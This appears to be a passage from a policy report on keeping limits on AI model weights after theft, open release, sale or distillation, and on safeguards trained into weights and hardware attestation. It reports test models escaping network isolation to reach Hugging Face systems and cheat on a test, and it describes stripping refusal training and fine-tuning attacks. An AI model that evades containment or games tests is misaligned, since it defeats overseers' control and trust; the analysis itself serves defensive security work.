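A thief also has ways around the cap. Storing each weight in 2 bits instead of 4 would halve the transfer time, although the model would probably perform worse. A pocket-sized drive can hold 1.4 terabytes, so the company has to search people as well as limit network transfers. The company must also sometimes move the whole file, for example to a new data centre, which requires an exception that an intruder could try to use.

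The cap reduces the probability that the weights get out (q in the formula from the comparison with biological containment), but it does not reduce the risk from a copy that is already outside.

### How well developers protect their weights

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by their resources and skills, and defines a security level for each. A company at Security Level 3 (SL3) should be able to withstand capable hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. SL4 is meant to stop most routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the kind they can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to counter the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority.

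The measures become much more demanding at the higher levels. At SL4, a company enforces its most important protections, including limits on the output rate, in hardware rather than ordinary software. It also needs four independent layers of security. At SL5 it needs eight, and it keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection except when customers are using the model. Rules on moving data must prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts out of the room.

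In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It also judged that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a serious problem for a hosted model, which must be online to answer its users. Some experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

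RAND warns that strong protection against hacking does not make up for weak protection against bribery or burglary, because an attacker can choose the easiest way in. If a developer invests heavily in network security but leaves an old copy of the weights on a test server, those weights are only as secure as that server.

More recent public evidence is thin. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted the five levels to protect a developer's know-how, such as a better training method. It concluded that stopping highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation. RAND's full report says the measures at the lower levels resemble industry practices that most leading developers "might already be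 implementing". That is a cautious guess about the industry in July 2026, not an audit of any company, and it concerns know-how rather than the weights.

A regulator should therefore hesitate to accept a safety case that addresses theft only by claiming the weights are secure. The developer could make that claim more precise by naming the security level it has reached and the kind of attacker that level is designed to stop. A claim of SL3 would cover theft by a disgruntled engineer but probably not by a foreign intelligence agency.

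Know-how is harder to contain than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation or by showing someone a screen. A cap that delays the theft of a 1.4-terabyte file for 130 days would let a page of notes through almost instantly. But someone with only the notes still has to train a model, instead of using stolen weights the same day.

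### Open release

A developer that releases a model openly gives up its deployment limits on purpose. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out, it also loses the ability to update the safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model for each downloaded copy. It can still do all of this for any version it hosts, but a customer it suspends from that version can download the model instead.

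An open release usually gives more people access to a model than a theft does. A thief may want to keep the weights private, because they are worth more to a spy agency or a competitor if nobody else has them. After an open release, anyone can publish a modified version, which others can then modify again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that public repositories hold millions of models, many derived from a fairly small number of original releases. The developer's safety tests covered the original, but nobody has to repeat them for a derivative, even if its maker has removed the safeguards the developer trained into it.

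There are good reasons to accept this for many models. According to the same paper, open weights allow private use on a person's own computer, independent audits, reproducible research, and versions for languages and subjects that large companies neglect. The paper opposes open release only for models at or near the frontier, arguing that the possible harm from an uncontrolled copy outweighs these benefits.

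Open release also removes the reason to secure individual copies of a model, which is why RAND excludes published models from its recommendations. A developer can spend years reaching SL4 and lose all the benefit by uploading the model once. The decision to publish therefore deserves at least as much attention from regulators as server security.

### Sale to another company

A sale is less abrupt than a theft because the buyer may get the filters, accounts and monitoring software along with the weights, and can then keep the whole deployment running. But the buyer can also change any part of it, and the seller may no longer exist to object.

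The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, is a current example. The company entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and held an auction on 1 December, where Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the bidding for its platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the models as part of the sale, along with the brand, website and apps. The winning bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

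Disney is separately buying a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, together with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The licence is non-exclusive, so the platform's buyer can keep using the same property. Character.AI did not say in its announcement whether the licence covers any model weights. If it does, two companies will have the right to run the same models under different limits after the sale.

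Character.AI's announcement describes Smirks and Pangs as committed to its "high safety and privacy standards", but it is much less clear that the buyer has any legal duty to keep them. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract the two companies signed on 16 November, when the price was still $10 million. Character.AI's promises in it about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators lapse when the sale closes. The buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after closing. The contract also requires a court order that places no duties on the buyer beyond those it has accepted.

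In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of Character.ai and its users' data. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) reports that the template contract of 5 November includes none of them and would have a buyer take the assets "as is". In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. Their main concern was children's conversations, not what the models can do.

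The deal appears to include one restriction. The company says no accounts or data of users under 18 will pass to the buyer. This protects some very sensitive records, but it does not limit how the buyer runs the models. The auction may have changed other terms of the November contract, and the court can still attach conditions when it considers the sale at a hearing planned for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

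Continuing duties are harder to impose in a bankruptcy sale, which normally aims to raise money for the people the company owes. Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims and other interests, as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Buyers usually pay more for assets without old obligations. A safety condition on the models would limit what the buyer could do with them and probably lower the price. Whether such a condition could also bind later buyers is a separate legal question.

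Licensing a model to another host leaves the developer with more influence than selling it, because the developer still owns the model. It can require daily caps, usage logs and regular inspections, and it can end the licence if the host breaks the rules. But ending the licence does not delete the weights from the host's disks. Unless special hardware enforces the terms, the developer depends on the host to apply the limits, report honestly and delete the weights when asked.

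### Relocation by the same owner

A company that moves its own model has the best chance of keeping its deployment limits. It knows what they were, has the software, and may still have the same legal duties. It can copy a filter or a list of user permissions to the new servers in minutes, but it has to set up physical limits again at the new site, such as leaving out a network connection or capping outgoing data in hardware.

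Suppose the chemistry company moves its model from its own isolated server room to rented machines. Its engineers copy over the filter and the program that counts daily computing, and both work as before. But the rented machines need a connection so the engineers can manage them remotely, and the hosting company's staff can enter the room. The off switch may also need changes, because it cut the power in the old building. The company has not broken any promise about the model, but two facts in its original safety case are no longer true.

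In the Fireworks breach, intruders reached the company's development machines through the provider that hosted them. A developer that rents hardware depends on the host's security as well as its own. After moving a model, it should also delete the copy at the old site, or it will have two places to protect and may forget about one.

A regulator can deal with relocation fairly simply by requiring a new inspection after any move, just as a laboratory might need fresh approval for a new building. The rule would need to define a move clearly, because large services start and stop instances in many data centres as demand changes, and inspecting every new machine would be impossible. A more practical rule might approve a standard setup and let the company use it anywhere that passes the same tests.

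### Distillation

Developers can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights file. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to one model, often called the teacher, and trains another, the student, to give similar answers. The student has its own weights and may have a different architecture. With enough good examples, it can acquire much of the teacher's skill at the tasks those examples cover.

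In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six AI companies based in China had used industrial-scale distillation to extract abilities from the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, had faced similar accusations earlier that year. Callahan reports that in February Anthropic, the developer of Claude, attributed 3.4 million of the 16 million exchanges it had identified to Moonshot.

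A cap on outgoing data offers little protection here. If each of those 3.4 million answers had been 1,000 words long, they would have totaled about 20 gigabytes, less than 2% of the 1.4-terabyte file in the earlier example. They also would not have stood out, because they were ordinary answers. The developer has to rely on limits that apply to individual customers, such as identity checks, rate caps for each account, and monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions. A company can partly evade these by spreading its questions over many accounts.

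Deployment limits such as filters and usage caps can slow distillation, but they don't apply to the finished student, whose owner can run it without them. The student also may not refuse the same requests as the teacher, because its developer can leave refusals out of the training data. Gaps in the teacher's knowledge are more likely to carry over. A teacher with almost no knowledge of virology can't pass it on to a student, although the student may have acquired some from another source.

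Distillation is usually less useful to an attacker than stealing the weights. The student's developer needs a reasonably capable starting model and the hardware and staff to train it, and the student may be weaker than the teacher on anything the questions did not cover. RAND included distillation among its 38 methods in 2024, but most of its experts said they were very unsure how well attacks specific to AI would work. The agencies' warning suggests that by 2026 they regarded distillation as a practical problem, and a law that protected only the weights file would not cover it.

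### When isolation fails but the weights stay

A deployment limit can also fail even if nobody takes the model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and then to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI said the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that the answers were in Hugging Face's datasets, so this was not an attempt to steal weights. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

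The network isolation did not hold, but the models were still running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems. OpenAI could still end the test, study the records and repair the isolation before running the models again. If a thief had been running the same models, Hugging Face would have had to defend itself without help from whoever was running them.

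The incident is therefore a reason to use several deployment limits at once. Monitoring and shutdown can reduce the damage when isolation fails, unless the failure disables them too. The incident is also a warning about theft, because a gap that lets a model reach the internet may let data out, including the weights if the model can access them. A developer can reduce this danger by keeping the machines that store the weights separate from those where the model can use tools.

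The response to the incident also showed a benefit of open models. Fortune reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safeguards. It switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, from leaving the company. Without the original developer's limits, a model can do work for a defender that those limits would block, as it can for a criminal.

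### What still restrains a new holder

Someone who holds the model and faces no technical limits still needs hardware. The 1.4-terabyte model runs at a useful speed only if the whole file fits in fast memory. An AI accelerator, a chip designed for AI calculations, might have 192 gigabytes of it. Dividing 1,400 by 192 gives 7.3, so the holder needs eight accelerators. Together they have 1,536 gigabytes, which leaves 136 for the conversation and other temporary data.

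The real Kimi K3 is slightly larger. Callahan gives the download size as about 1.56 terabytes, an average of nearly 4.5 bits per weight. That is slightly more than eight accelerators of this size can hold, so a holder would need a ninth or would have to keep part of the model in slower memory. Kimi K3 uses only some of its weights for each fragment of text, which reduces calculation, but the machine still has to store all of them.

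Most individuals can't afford to buy eight accelerators, but a company, a university or a criminal group with some money easily can, and a holder can also rent them. The cost matters more for large operations. If one eight-accelerator server could run 50 AI agents at a time, a thief who wanted 10,000 agents would need 200 servers, or 1,600 accelerators. Hardware therefore loosely limits how much a holder can do with the model. It would hardly restrict someone who needs only a few correct answers about a dangerous chemical, and it will restrict holders less as chips improve and people find ways to shrink models.

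A copy that is missing a large part of the file will probably produce nonsense. A language model calculates in a series of layers, each of which uses the results of the one before, so the remaining layers would receive the wrong input. If the company with the 1-megabit cap notices the theft on day 30, the thief has less than a quarter of the file, and the company has very likely prevented the theft of a usable model. With an uncapped connection, the company would have had about three hours to notice.

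But an incomplete copy may still be useful. A model can still work after losing some of its weights, and a skilled holder might repair a small gap with further training. If a customer of a company like Fireworks had fine-tuned a published model, a thief could download the original and would need to steal only the parts the customer had changed.

The law may also restrain a holder if someone can identify it. This should be easy after a sale, but the Character.AI case shows that it is not automatic. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was created only on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, so a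 regulator that wanted to impose limits on the models would now at least know whom to contact.

A thief is harder to find. Fireworks reported its breach to the police, and investigators attributed the first attack to a well-known criminal group, but identifying a group is much easier than getting its members into court. The victim may not know about the theft for a long time. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers, such as state-backed groups, go undiscovered for years. If a foreign intelligence agency has the weights, a lawsuit is unlikely to achieve much.

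Openly released models are hard to trace because they have so many holders, and each new version makes it harder to tell who is responsible. With distillation, the US agencies could name six companies, but they would still have to show which abilities a company took from another's model and which it developed itself. Even when a court has the right defendant, it can order the weights deleted but can't easily confirm that the defendant has handed over every copy.

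## Limits trained into the weights and how well they survive modification

When a model's weights leave the developer's servers, only the limits trained into them remain. A developer can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, keep dangerous material out of its training data, try to erase dangerous knowledge after training, or train the model to resist later changes. It can also confine some abilities to separate parts of the weights and leave those parts out of a release. Someone with the weights can undo the weakest limits in minutes. The strongest have withstood thousands of steps of training meant to remove them, but only in models much smaller than today's best.

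### Refusal training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of documents. In refusal training, which comes later, the developer collects dangerous requests, has the model answer them, scores refusals higher than helpful answers, and adjusts the weights to make refusals more likely. After many rounds, the model also refuses similar requests that were not in the collection. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place.

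In May 2026, the Financial Times tested how easily someone could reverse this training. According to its article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), it removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The modified model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of the poison ricin. Toxicology references print that figure, so the answer is better evidence that the safeguards were gone than that the model could help a poisoner. The newspaper and the AI safety group Alice also tested a modified version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded room and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

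The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

The downloads matter because once one person publishes a modified model, everyone else can get it with no skill and almost no budget. A developer planning an open release should therefore base the budget B on what the most capable person willing to share the result could spend, not on what a typical user could.

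The gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger, according to evidence cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The guide adds that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident. A company that adapts an open model to its own paperwork might damage the safeguards without noticing.

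### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead remove dangerous documents before pretraining, so the model never learns what they contain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed public tests of this method and the source of the 25,000-paper figure quoted earlier. The researchers came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on all the data, and the others on versions without most of the material related to biological threats.

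The full filter works in two stages, using key terms that a language model picked out from 24,453 biology documents. First, a simple program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training set, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did. A small AI classifier then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain threat-related material, and those that score above a threshold are left out. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 AI chips.

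The researchers also tried a cruder version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught. This removed 8% to 10% of the documents, many of them harmless. In the final stage of training, where the researchers used the classifier, it roughly halved the number of documents removed.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. On the standard version of this test, anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone. They also prepared a harder test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, while their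 scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The researchers then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text over about 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and for more than ten times longer than models protected by the best methods that developers apply after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those other methods but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Filtering was less effective against one attack that directly altered the model's internal calculations. That attack raised scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the harder one.

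The attack's 10,000 training steps took only 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $136 at a rental price of $4 per chip per hour. The same training on a model 100 times larger would cost roughly $13,600, which a criminal group could afford. The attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training, and the researchers stopped before the resistance failed. A determined attacker with the weights could train for much longer, so the result gives only a minimum for the effort needed to overcome the resistance.

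Other developers have had mixed results. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of Anthropic's experimental models. The filtering preserved the models' useful abilities and cut their advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, so most of that advantage remained.

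*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that filtering the training data of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, had little effect. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. In a comparison with o4-mini, a similar model trained on the full datasets, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. A model can probably learn a subject quite well from half the usual documents, so this is weak evidence against a filter that removes nearly all of them.

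*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews these and other experiments and concludes that filtering can create durable limits when it covers an entire scientific or engineering field, but not when the target is a general tendency, such as toxic language, or a narrow scientific topic. It is unclear whether filtering would work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters, and Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

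Filtering dangerous material out of training data can also make a model less safe. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a filtered model might be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it for malicious purposes. For example, a model trained without information on nerve agents may not recognise an order for their ingredients. This objection is stronger for a hosted model, where a refusal can still stop the user, than for a stolen one, where the holder can remove refusals.

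### Dangerous information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use material it never learned when that material is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The closed-book version showed the model only the question, while the open-book version also included the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

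The text in a prompt is part of the environment E, and someone who steals the model can connect it to a search engine or a library of virology papers that the developer withheld. Even the most durable limit in the weights therefore depends partly on limits on the deployment.

The size of this problem depends on what the holder could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a dangerous document with a search tool could also read it without AI, so the model may add little. They wrote the open-book questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the summary. Answering them shows that the model can find a fact in a paragraph, which is much easier than using a research paper to rescue a failed experiment. But a more capable model might manage the harder task too, and then the model's lack of knowledge would offer much less protection.

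Circuit breaking, which a developer applies after pretraining, trains the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity while ordinary text produces the same activity as before. It often stopped models from answering the open-book questions, even though the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering protected against several attacks better than either method alone. However, none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

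The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This training did not clearly improve on filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, which is the most expensive part of building a model. Unlearning starts with a finished model. The developer assembles one set of documents for the model to forget and another for it to retain. A program then adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on the first set, and checks its performance on the second to limit the damage to other abilities. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after pretraining, unlearning is much cheaper than pretraining again.

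Unlearning often seems to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. A model that had lost its knowledge of virology could not recover it from ten examples about something else. More likely, the knowledge was still in the weights and unlearning had only stopped the model from using it.

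*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstands at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when independent researchers test it. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 10,000 steps, but the comparison is rough because a step can involve a few examples or thousands. Each step in the *Deep Ignorance* attack covered about 30,000 tokens. To compare two developers' claims, a regulator would need to know the amount of data and the cost as well as the number of steps.

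The two figures also come from overlapping groups of researchers. Stephen Casper, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, was a lead writer of the *Consensus*. However, a separate experiment by the research company AE Studio and Anthropic supports the basic pattern. Filtered models strongly resisted malicious fine-tuning, while a model treated with an unlearning method recovered almost everything the method had supposedly removed.

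### Tamper-resistant training as an optimisation problem

Some researchers try to build resistance to later changes into the training itself. Let U(W) be the model's performance on useful tasks, and let H(W) be its performance on harmful ones. As before, m is a modification and B is the holder's budget. If h is the highest harmful performance that the developer will accept, the goal is to:

choose W to maximise U(W), subject to H(m(W)) ≤ h for every modification m that costs at most B

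The condition covers the model after an attack as well as the model as released. In practice, a developer might turn the condition into a penalty and maximise:

U(W) − λ × (the highest H(m(W)) that any attack within B can reach)

The number λ sets how much useful performance the developer will give up to prevent each unit of harmful performance. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while with a very large λ the best solution may be a model that is bad at everything.

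No one can try every attack, so training uses simulated ones. In each round, a program copies the current weights, attacks the copy with brief harmful fine-tuning, and measures how harmful the copy is afterward. The program then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would leave them less harmful. It also trains them on ordinary material to keep U high, and repeats the process with other attacks.

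A training round that simulates a 500-step attack needs roughly 500 times as much computing as an ordinary training step, and simulating 10,000 steps would need 20 times as much as that. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train against short attacks and hope that the resistance extends to longer ones. O'Brien and colleagues left a well-known method of this type, called TAR, out of their comparison because it needed a lot of computing and was delicate. In earlier tests, it had also resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

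Attackers have an optimisation problem of their own, because a model that agrees to everything but has forgotten how to reason is not much use to them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, take this into account. They count an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test:

choose m to maximise H(m(W)), subject to U(m(W)) ≥ 0.9 × U(W)

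Researchers tested 21 open models against nine kinds of attack, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with special defences, including TAR. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74 while reducing general ability by no more than 10%. Scores rose when the researchers allowed a 20% loss.

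These results measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A high score means that the model tries to help, though a weak model may still give poor help. But the defences were supposed to protect refusals, and they largely failed to do so.

One reason for the earlier optimism is that inventors often test a defence against attacks similar to those they used to train it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found published claims of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by other researchers found resistance to several hundred. A safety case that relies on such a defence should therefore include attacks by people who did not design the defence.

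### Separable modules

Filtering training data gives every user of a model the same knowledge. If a vaccine laboratory needs a model that understands virology and the public should have one that doesn't, the developer has to train two models. With four sensitive subjects, the developer would need 16 models to cover every combination.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), the experiment by AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a way to get all 16 from a single training run. Before training, the researchers add a small block of extra weights to each layer for every sensitive subject. The blocks for one subject together form a module. When the model reads a virology document, it predicts the text using both its general weights and the virology module. To correct the prediction errors, the training program updates the virology module more often than the general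 weights, which it sometimes leaves unchanged. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the virology module. During training on ordinary text, the program occasionally switches on a random module so that the general weights work well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete a module to remove most of what the model knows about that subject.

The first test used a tiny model trained on children's stories. Deleting the module for a topic such as aliens left a model almost identical to one that had never read about aliens. The second test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on general text and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting the modules removed the abilities nearly as well as filtering did, and the resulting model was similarly robust to malicious fine-tuning.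 The virology results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters.

The method also did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. A filter treats an unlabelled virology document as ordinary text, so the whole model learns from it. With all the modules switched on, most of the learning from such a document still went into the virology module. This could matter a lot, because nobody can label billions of web pages perfectly.

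The researchers measured a model's ability in relative terms, by how far through training an ordinary model would be when it predicted text equally well. By this measure, larger models fell further behind in the subject they were missing, but in absolute terms they were still better at it than smaller models. A regulator who cares about what a model can do would need the absolute figure.

Anthropic has not used the method in its Claude models or tested it at the scale of leading systems. The tests measured how well the models predict text, not how well they do real tasks. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so mixed with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

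Where the developer keeps the modules matters as much as how it trains them. If it publishes the general weights and stores the virology module on a separate, well-guarded server, people who download the model don't get the module. If it keeps everything in one file and switches modules on for approved customers, the switch is only a deployment limit, because a thief who takes the file gets all the modules.

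### The UK AI Security Institute's ratings

In August 2025, researchers on the safeguards team at the UK AI Security Institute rated the available methods for open models in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. They described the ratings as best guesses and said that no current method offers a hard guarantee. They considered the most important methods to be filtering training data to reduce the risk and auditing models with full access to the weights to measure it. The table gives their main judgements.

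| Method | The institute's assessment |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Among the two most important methods, but difficult to do accurately on web-scale data |
| Audits with full access to the weights | Among the two most important methods, because testers can estimate the worst case after fine-tuning |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Dozens of training examples can easily undo current methods in minutes |
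| Filters and monitors released with the model | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unsophisticated users |
| Marking or tracing the weights | Possible to evade with some effort, but useful for investigations |
| Withdrawing a released model | Cannot recall existing copies, but can slow their spread |
| Keeping the weights of high-risk models private | Can be a strong defence against many of the risks |

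The institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so its high rating of filtering is not independent evidence. Its low rating of tamper-resistant fine-tuning has held up well, since Hossain and colleagues reached much the same conclusion a year later with far more systematic tests. The ratings predate the work on separable modules, which Tse and colleagues still describe as proven only at small scale.

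### Fine-tuning a model for harm before release

A developer has to try to remove a limit in the weights to measure how strong it is, because testing the model as released can be misleading. OpenAI's gpt-oss originally scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the company's researchers fine-tuned it, it scored higher than human experts.

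That result comes from a study by Wallace and colleagues, the first large public test of this kind. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers stated B unusually clearly. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialised data and several million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a similar model from scratch.

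They made one version that almost never refused, with no serious loss of general ability. They trained another to answer difficult biology questions with the help of a web browser, and a third to solve hacking challenges. They compared the results with those of o3, a stronger model that OpenAI offered only through its servers, and of open models from other companies.

In biology, the fine-tuned model improved considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's tests, and about the same as o3 on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. It was generally the strongest open model, but usually by a small margin. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

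The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The model had not refused those tasks to begin with, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly. Like o3, it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

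OpenAI published the weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

The decision relied partly on marginal risk, the risk gpt-oss added beyond that of other available open models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if each new release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass this test while the total risk keeps rising, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

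In 2026, Hossain and colleagues released *TamperBench*, a free toolkit that lets other developers run a wide range of attacks on their models without building everything themselves. It is less ambitious than OpenAI's study in one respect, because its main tests measure lost refusals rather than the most harm an expert team could train into a model. Tse and colleagues call for worst-case fine-tuning tests before any frontier open release, but Bengio and colleagues found in July 2026 that such tests were still uncommon.

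### What the tests cannot show about later attacks

A red team can try only some of the attacks that a holder could afford. The most harmful result it finds can be equal to the true worst case or below it, but never above it:

highest H(m(W)) among the attacks tried ≤ highest H(m(W)) among all attacks within B

A successful attack therefore proves that a limit is weak, while a failed one only suggests that it is strong. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they might have missed something. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, and did not try further pretraining on the biology documents that had been filtered out.

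The budget also buys more each year. Suppose an attack costs $1 million when a developer publishes a model, and cheaper chips and better methods halve that cost every year. After five years, the attack costs about $31,000, and far more people can afford to modify the same weights. If the developer had claimed only that no attack costing less than $100,000 would work, the claim would have been true at first but false within four years.

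Falling prices are at least somewhat predictable, but a new method can suddenly make an attack cheaper, and a later model may be able to write the specialised training data that once required a team of experts. A test run in 2025 can't show how well a model's limits would survive a method invented in 2027.

Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any major change to a model's training, tools or form of release. If the weights have been published or stolen, the developer can learn from a new test that an old limit has failed, but can't repair the copies other people already hold.

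## Encrypting weights so that they run only on approved hardware

A developer can keep some control over copies of a model on other people's machines by encrypting the weights and choosing which machines get the key. Software around the model still enforces the limits, but nobody can use the model without that software.

Ordinary encryption protects weights only while they are stored or sent over a network. A computer has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and whoever controls the computer can then copy them. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers can't yet handle the scale and speed that AI models need, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design for protected AI services. A related technique can prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model, but it slows the model by several orders of magnitude,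 according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

The reference design instead relies on hardware with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the computer whose memory the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed report that identifies the hardware and the software running on it.

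### From starting the server to answering a chemist

Suppose the first company in the chemistry case licenses its model to the second but wants to keep its output filter and daily cap on computing in force. It builds both into the program that runs the model. It calculates the program's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the program, and puts the hash on a list of approved software. It then encrypts the weights, sends them to the second company and keeps the decryption key on its own key server.

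NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a sequence much like this one:

1. The second company starts the program in protected memory, and the hardware calculates the program's hash as it loads.
2. The program asks the key server for the key. The server replies with a random number that it will accept only once, so nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The processor and the AI accelerator produce a report containing the hash, the random number and a temporary public key. They sign it with keys that trace back to the chip manufacturers.
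4. The key server checks the signatures, the random number and the list of approved software. It rejects the report if the firmware is unexpected or a security feature is off.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the program in protected memory can read it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory.
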